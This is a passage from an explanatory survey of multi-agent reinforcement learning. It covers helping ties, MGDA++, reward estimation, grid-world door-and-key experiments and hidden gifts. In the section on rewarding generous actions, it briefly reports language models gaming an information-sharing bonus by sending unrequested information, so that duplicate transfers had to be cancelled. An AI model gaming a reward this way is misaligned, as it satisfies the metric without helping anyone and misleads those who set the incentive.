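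When helping has a cost *c*, Player 1's two gradients point in opposite directions. At *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, its own gradient has length 0.025, which is below the threshold, so Player 1 ignores the cost and moves towards A. At *c* = 0.3, the length is 0.075, so both gradients count. Some weighted average of them is zero, so Player 1 stays at *p* = 0.5. A learner that followed only its own reward would have moved to B.

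MGDA++ can also take an agent slightly past its own best outcome. When an agent's return is at its peak, its gradient is zero, so the algorithm follows the other agents' gradients until that agent's return has dropped noticeably. Le and Ta note that MGDA++ therefore misses some Pareto-optimal solutions, and they think this is unavoidable without a search that looks ahead.

### What the theorem covers

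Le and Ta prove a convergence result for MGDA++ when it minimises two convex, smooth functions, one for each goal. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, and smooth here means that the gradient changes at a rate of at most L. Each function must also reach its minimum somewhere, and the set of points where their sum is no higher than at the start must be bounded. For any margin δ, if ε is below √(2Lδ) and the algorithm uses a prescribed step size, then every convergent subsequence of its steps has a limit that is either Pareto-optimal or within δ of a Pareto-optimal point on both goals.

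The proof uses a step size for which the sum of the two functions never rises. The argument fails with three or more goals because the gradients that the algorithm keeps can nearly cancel. The step can then be shorter than a discarded gradient, and the loss on that gradient's goal can outweigh the gains.

The theorem does not cover policy learning. An agent's return is generally not a convex or concave function of a neural network's parameters. Even without a network, the expected reward in the sofa game is *pq*, which is neither. The return functions also change during training as the other agents learn, and there are often more than two agents. The theorem does not even cover the two-by-two game, because it assumes parameters without limits, and Player 2's return of 2*p* has no maximum unless *p* has one. If a logistic function limits *p*, the return is no longer concave. The calculation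 above still shows MGDA++ moving the pair from most starting points to near (A, A), but that result comes from the arithmetic of this game.

The theorem also assumes exact gradients, but a learning program has to estimate them from samples. Fernando and colleagues point out that MGDA's weights depend nonlinearly on the gradients, so noise in the estimates biases the average step. In Le and Ta's game, the bias happens to help. When Player 1's estimate of its own gradient is slightly negative, the shortest vector is zero and Player 1 stays put. When the estimate is slightly positive, Player 1 moves towards A by the estimated amount. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average step is about 0.04, compared with 2 for following the partner's gradient alone. This may be one reason ordinary MGDA also learned to open a door for its partner in Le and Ta's grid world.

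Recent methods that correct for noise do not solve the underlying problem, because they try to recover the step that exact gradients would give, which is zero here. Fernando and colleagues do this with a running estimate of each gradient. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, switch to fixed weights when the gradients are nearly identical, because MGDA is most sensitive to noise in that case. Fixed weights would break the tie, but the gradients here are 0 and 2, which are far enough apart that the method would normally keep using MGDA.

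Noise creates the opposite risk for MGDA++. If sampling errors push the length of an agent's own gradient above ε, the algorithm keeps that gradient and can stall as MGDA does, so ε has to be larger than the noise.

### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

All these remedies require knowing or estimating the partner's reward. That reward is available when one designer trains all the agents together, as in MADDPG, but Mohamed and colleagues object that agents outside a simulation rarely have access to it. For example, different manufacturers of self-driving cars have no reason to share their cars' objectives with each other.

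Their alternative lets an agent see what others observe and do during training, but not their rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to the others' experiences to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. It then uses these estimates in the usual way, for instance by adding a weighted sum of them to its own reward.

They tested this on a task close to Le and Ta's. In *Escape Room*, an agent loses 1 by pulling a lever, and if at least three of five agents pull it in the same step, any agent at the door earns 10. Independent PPO agents never learned to pull the lever. The best agents with estimated rewards and the agents that saw the true rewards both reached the maximum total of 17. In a game about leaving apples to regrow, agents with estimated rewards earned twice the total of independent agents but did worse than agents with true rewards.

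In the cross-wired flats, this method would break the tie even though the players value help differently. Player 1 has learned that being helped is worth 1, so when Player 1 plays A, it credits Player 2 with a gain of 1 instead of 2. Its gap between A and B is then *w* instead of 2*w*, which is still positive. Player 2 overestimates Player 1's gain, so its gap is 2*w* instead of *w*.

The method works only if the agents are rewarded for the same things. Suppose Player 2 were rewarded when Player 1 played B. Player 1's model, built from its own experience, would still assign a higher value to a partner playing A, so Player 1 would play A every time and Player 2 would never get a reward. Player 2 would do better if Player 1 chose at random. The model also has to be trained on some rewards first. If both players start at (B, B) and never explore, each learns that everything has zero value, and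 the tie remains.

A designer who knows which action is generous can reward that action directly, without using the partner's reward. In the language-model experiment described earlier, Yadav and colleagues paid the sender $1,000 for each truthful piece of information, a tenth of what a completed task earned. OpenAI's o3 went from about 34 completed tasks to about 100, while a perfect team would complete roughly 204. GPT-5-mini improved by 75%, and Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared freely, did 5% worse. Written instructions to send information when asked raised o3's result by 83% without any payment.

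A bonus rewards the action whether or not it helps anyone. Some models in the experiment began sending information that nobody had requested, and the environment had to cancel duplicate transfers so that agents could not collect the bonus twice for the same piece. Similarly, paying residents of the cross-wired flats to press the button would lead them to press it even when nobody was at the door.

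## Experiments with doors and keys

Le and Ta trained five methods on four small grid maps to see whether agents that learn from their own rewards fail there, as they do in the matrix game. That game is small enough to solve by hand, but agents on a map must also find the door, the key and the goal before helping is useful.

### Le and Ta's four maps

The agents move in four directions. An agent earns 10 the first time in an episode that it reaches its goal, an apple of its own colour, and loses 0.1 whenever it bumps into a wall or another agent. A door stays open only while some agent stands on the key square of the same colour, so a helper has to stay there while its partner walks through.

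- In Door, one agent must pass a door to reach its goal. A helper can hold the door open but gains nothing from doing so.
- In Dead End, one agent has a goal at the far end of the map, and three others can get in its way.
- In Two Corridors, each of two agents walks to a goal in its own corridor and needs no help. One goal is halfway along, and the other is at the far end.
- In Two Rooms, two agents start in separate locked rooms, and neither can open its own door. One can free the other, which can then return the favour or go straight to its own goal.

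IQL, IPPO and MAPPO are own-reward learners here, with each MAPPO actor following only its own agent's reward. The other two methods add MGDA and MGDA++ to the same MAPPO program, and MGDA++ ignores gradients below a threshold. Le and Ta trained every method for 500,000 steps with three random seeds and gave each agent its own actor or Q-network.

The table gives the average score per episode, followed by ± and the spread between runs. Where no spread is shown, it rounded to 0.0, except for the three agents averaged as −14.3, which had spreads of 0.8 to 2.2.

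| Map and agent | IQL | IPPO | MAPPO | MAPPO with MGDA | MAPPO with MGDA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, agent behind the door | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Door, helper | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −6.9 ± 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Dead End, agent with the goal | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 ± 4.7 |
| Dead End, average of the other three | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −14.3 | 0.0 |
| Two Corridors, agent 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
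| Two Corridors, agent 2 | 9.9 | 9.9 ± 0.1 | 10.0 | −1.1 ± 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Two Rooms, agent 1 | −5.6 ± 8.0 | 6.5 ± 3.6 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Two Rooms, agent 2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −17.7 ± 0.9 | 9.8 ± 0.2 |

Door is the map closest to the matrix game. The agent behind the door reached its goal with MGDA++ but not with any of the own-reward methods. The MGDA++ helper scored 0.0 while holding the door open, so its own reward was the same whether or not it helped.

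An arbitrary choice is less likely to be generous on a map than in the matrix, where half of a player's actions are generous. If an indifferent helper settled at random on one of 15 squares, only one of which opens the door, it would hold the door open in one run out of 15 on average. There would then be a 54% chance that all nine runs (three methods with three seeds each) failed.

The collision penalty can also bias the choice. If an agent explores with ε = 0.1 and has four possible moves, it bumps into a neighbouring wall on 2.5% of its steps, which lowers its average reward by 0.0025 per step. A key square beside a wall is therefore slightly worse for the helper than an open square, and the tie becomes one of the near-ties discussed earlier.

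Ordinary MGDA also got the agent through the door, but its helper lost 6.9 per episode, the equivalent of 69 collisions. Le and Ta attribute this to the premature stop described earlier, which occurred once the first agent had learned its route. The same thing happened in Two Corridors, where agent 1 reached its nearer goal and agent 2 then failed to learn a task it could have done alone. IQL, which ignores the partner's reward, scored 9.9 for both agents on that map, so taking that reward into account badly can produce worse results than ignoring it.

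### Two Rooms and Dead End

In Two Rooms, one tie leads to another. Like the waiting agent described earlier, the freed agent loses nothing by opening its partner's door after reaching its own goal, but doing so earlier delays it. If the freed agent doesn't open the door, its partner gains nothing by freeing it, so the partner faces a tie too. MAPPO's scores of zero are consistent with neither agent getting out.

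IPPO's scores are consistent with one agent escaping without helping the other. In Le and Ta's description of the map, agent 1 opens the first door, so agent 2 should escape and score higher. Instead, agent 1 scored higher. Le and Ta also attribute agent 1's early successes under MAPPO to agent 2's exploration, so the agents' numbers are probably swapped in the results.

Le and Ta set MAPPO's entropy bonus to zero, which may explain why its results differ from IPPO's. With a bonus, an indifferent agent keeps moving at random and sometimes lands on the key square. Without one, the agent stopped doing this, and its partner's reward disappeared. The partner's score thus seems to have depended on a setting unrelated to the partner, although the two methods also have different critics.

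IQL's average of −5.6 on this map may reflect one bad run rather than a general failure, since one run near −17 and two near zero would give that average and spread. Le and Ta suggest that the agent struggled with its partner's changing behaviour, a problem that IQL's replay buffer makes worse by keeping old experience.

In Dead End, only MGDA++ got the agent to its goal with any regularity, and it succeeded in one run and failed completely in the other two (3.3 ± 4.7). The other three agents could earn nothing there and only had to keep out of the way. Since even MGDA++ usually failed, the long route to the goal may explain the failures just as well as ties do.

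### Ties or poor exploration

Poor exploration could also explain the zeros in Door. The agent can reach its goal only if it crosses while the helper is on the key square. If that never happens in training, nobody receives a reward, and even a learner that takes its partner's reward into account has nothing to learn from.

Two Corridors is a partial control for Door. IQL found a goal at the far end of a corridor, so it could explore over a long distance. But one agent can do that alone, whereas Door needs two agents in the right places at the same time.

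MAPPO and MGDA++ make a better comparison because they used the same networks and settings, with no entropy bonus, and differed only in how they turned rewards into updates. MGDA++ solved Door in all three runs, so random movement early in training must have produced some successes to learn from. A MAPPO helper that reached the key by chance would have had no incentive to return to it. This is good evidence that MAPPO fails because of its objective, but it does not extend to IQL, which explores differently.

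Earlier work with the map also suggests that agents can reach the goal. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) introduced Door and Dead End, in versions with two agents, in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They first trained the agent behind the door with ordinary Q-learning while the helper moved at random. After 300,000 steps, or 12,000 episodes of 25 steps, the agent had learned to head for the apple. A helper moving at random therefore opens the door often enough for its partner to learn, at least on their map and with Q-values stored in a table instead of a neural network.

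In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) trained a single agent to pick up a key and open a door. Deep Q-learning never got above 50% success, even after an extensive search for better settings, and did worse than a policy-gradient method. Because the agent had no partner, ties of the kind Le and Ta describe could not have caused this. IQL's zero in Door may partly reflect the same weakness in deep Q-learning.

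Three seeds are also very few. A method that solved Door in half of all runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. Pooling IQL, IPPO and MAPPO gives nine failures, which rule out a common success rate above about 28% at the 5% level. The methods could still succeed occasionally through luck with ties.

Le and Ta did not train agents on the sum of the rewards, or on their own reward plus a fraction of their partner's. In Door, either would give the helper a reason to stand on the key square. The results show that MGDA++ beats own-reward learning on this map, but not that it beats reward sharing, the simplest remedy. Le and Ta also did not run MADDPG, and they do not report the helpers' Q-values or how often the helpers visited the key square, which would show directly whether the values had tied.

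### Helpers with no goal of their own

Franzmeyer and colleagues did run MADDPG in a task where helpers could protect another agent. Their main interest was in whether a helper can be useful without knowing what its partner wants. In their version of Door, the helper has no reward from the environment at all, so every action ties. They broke the tie by rewarding the helper for its partner's freedom of choice, which they measured in three ways:

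- the number of different positions the partner could reach within *n* steps
- the entropy of the partner's position after *n* steps
- the entropy of the partner's next action, which is cheaper to compute

The helper learned to stand on the switch when it had a long enough look-ahead and a high enough discount factor (the weight on later rewards), because an open door gave its partner more places to go. With a short look-ahead and a low discount factor, it left the door shut. In Dead End, a short look-ahead and a high discount factor led the helper to block the corridor containing its partner's apple. Because the corridor is narrow, keeping the partner out preserved the partner's choices, but it also made the apple unreachable. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran ten simulations for each setting, and all ten gave the same result every time.

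This remedy doesn't need access to the partner's reward, but it relies instead on a guess about what partners generally want. The guess worked well in a task where two agents had to stand beside the same apple to collect it. A helper trained on its partner's choices did about as well as one trained on the shared reward.

The MADDPG experiment used a game of tag in which three adversaries chased a leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues added three helpers that the other agents could not see but could bump into. They trained the helpers with a variant of MADDPG while the leader's and adversaries' policies stayed fixed, and averaged the results over five seeds.

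| Helpers | Catches per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 7.55 ± 0.56 |
| Moving at random | 7.12 ± 1.08 |
| Penalised only for leaving the arena | 6.80 ± 1.12 |
| Given the leader's reward | 6.94 ± 1.13 |
| Given the leader's reward and the arena penalty | 6.80 ± 1.37 |
| Rewarded for the leader's choices, with the arena penalty | 2.87 ± 0.96 |

The helpers with only an arena penalty each learn from their own reward, but their actions can change the leader's reward. As long as they stay inside the arena, they get the same reward whether they protect the leader or ignore it. They protected it hardly better than helpers that moved at random, as we would expect from the argument about ties.

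However, helpers that received the leader's reward, and so had a reason to protect the leader, did no better. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that a penalty on each catch came too rarely to learn from, whereas the leader's freedom of choice gave a signal at every step. The tie therefore does not explain why helpers trained on their own reward failed, because they would probably have failed without it. Adding a partner's reward removes the tie in principle, but the signal may still be too weak to train on.

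### Hidden gifts

Malenfant and Richards studied a task in which helping does benefit the helper, but only later and only if the partner uses the help. Two agents share a four-by-four grid with two doors and a single key. An agent receives a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door. Once both doors are open, each agent receives another 1.0 and the episode ends. An agent that has opened its door must therefore drop the key so that the other can use it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner dropped it there or never touched it. Malenfant and Richards call this kind of unobserved help a hidden gift.

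Suppose an agent has opened its door and is still holding the key. It earns nothing more by keeping the key. If it drops the key, its partner finds it and opens the other door with probability *p*, say 20 steps later. With γ = 0.99, dropping the key is worth 0.82*p*, which is 0.82 with a partner that always succeeds but only 0.04 with an untrained partner that succeeds 5% of the time. The two choices tie exactly only if the partner never uses the key, as in the sofa game. In Le and Ta's Door, the helper gains nothing however skilled its partner is.

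The researchers tested nine algorithms, including MAPPO, IPPO, COMA, QMIX, value decomposition networks and a plain policy-gradient method. They did not test IQL or MADDPG. Every agent had a network with memory. The researchers ran ten seeds, each with 32 copies of the environment and 10,000 episodes per copy.

With every algorithm, the trained agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random, which succeeded in only a few per cent of episodes. MAPPO agents learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key. Agents trained with QMIX and value decomposition networks, which learn from the group's value, stopped dropping it altogether and did badly even at opening their own doors. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

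When each agent could see its own previous action, plain policy-gradient agents opened both doors far more often than chance, but MAPPO, QMIX and COMA still failed. Malenfant and Richards reason that an agent can connect dropping the key with the later reward only if it knows that it dropped the key. Agents that saw their last eight actions did about as well as those that saw one, but shuffling the order of the eight brought success close to zero.

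Malenfant and Richards also ran a test close to Le and Ta's condition. They took the policy-gradient agents that could solve the task and removed the collective reward, leaving only the 0.5 for an agent's own door. Dropping the key after use then affected only the partner's reward, and joint success disappeared. Because the algorithm, map and means of exploring were unchanged, this is cleaner evidence than Door provides that agents stop helping when they lose their stake in it.

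If agents were truly indifferent to holding the key, they would sometimes drop it during the rest of a 150-step episode, so an exact tie alone does not explain why joint success vanished completely. A plausible reason is that an agent that drops the key before opening the door loses its 0.5 reward. The agent learns not to drop keys, and its neural network generalizes this to similar situations where dropping the key would not reduce its reward. The choice at a tie may then be biased against helping in every run, making help less likely than if agents chose at random.

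An extra reward for dropping the key after use made the agents learn faster, but they still struggled. A penalty for each step spent holding the key after use led them to avoid the key entirely, because an agent that never picks it up is never penalized.

### The correction term

Even the successful agents varied a lot between runs. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the collective reward, which depends on a partner whose policy keeps changing. They add a term to the policy gradient of agent *j*:

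∇*J*(θⱼ) = E[∇log πⱼ(*a* | *o*) Q(*o*, *a*) + Ψ ∇θⱼ∇θᵢ *J*_c(θᵢ)]

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, *J*_c(θᵢ) is the part of the partner's return that comes from the collective reward. The double gradient measures how the partner's incentive to pursue that reward changes when agent *j* changes its own parameters. The scale factor Ψ is 1 divided by the average log-probability of the action at the end of the episode. In a version called self-correction, each agent uses its own parameters and policy in place of its partner's, so it needs no access to the partner.

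Over 26,000 episodes, agents with and without the self-correction term all reached fairly high success rates, but those with it had the most consistent results. The researchers also tested learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour affects its partner's next update. LOLA agents reached a similar median success rate but were less stable. Reversing the sign of the self-correction term made agents compete for the key and stop dropping it.

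The experiments support the term better than the derivation does. One step of the derivation replaces the reward times the gradient of a log-probability with the log-probability times the gradient of the reward, and these are not equal in general. The method also requires specifying in advance which part of the reward is collective.

Neither method would resolve Le and Ta's tie. Malenfant and Richards show that their term is zero when there is no collective reward. LOLA would also fail in the matrix game, because Player 2's update is zero whatever Player 1 does, so Player 1 cannot influence what Player 2 learns.

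### Free help in 2026

In the language-model experiment by Yadav and colleagues, described earlier, the models could also help each other without losing anything themselves. When they had to request information as well as send it, some reached about 80% of the best possible result and others stayed below 20%, and more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. The researchers expect cooperation to be harder in practice, because their experiment removed any strategic reason to withhold information.

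In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-step game. In the first step, agent A can give up 0.1 of its own reward so that agent B receives 1. In the second, B can give A a reward of 9 without losing any reward itself. B also receives 10 or nothing in the second step, depending on which of two equally likely states the game is in.

Lu and colleagues used a computer to list all the equilibria without randomisation. If B's choice can depend only on the current state, A has no reason to help, and B's expected return is always 5. A's expected return depends on how B breaks its tie between helping and not helping. It is 0 if B helps in neither state, 4.5 if B helps in one and 9 if B helps in both.

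If B can also remember what A did, two more outcomes appear, (4.4, 6) and (8.9, 6), with A's return first. In the better one, B helps only if A helped, so A gives up 0.1 and gets 9 in return. B loses nothing by following this rule, whether it helps or not, because both actions are worth the same to it. But for the same reason, B never learns the rule from its own reward. The outcome (0, 5) is still an equilibrium, so memory makes a better result possible but doesn't rule out the worst one.
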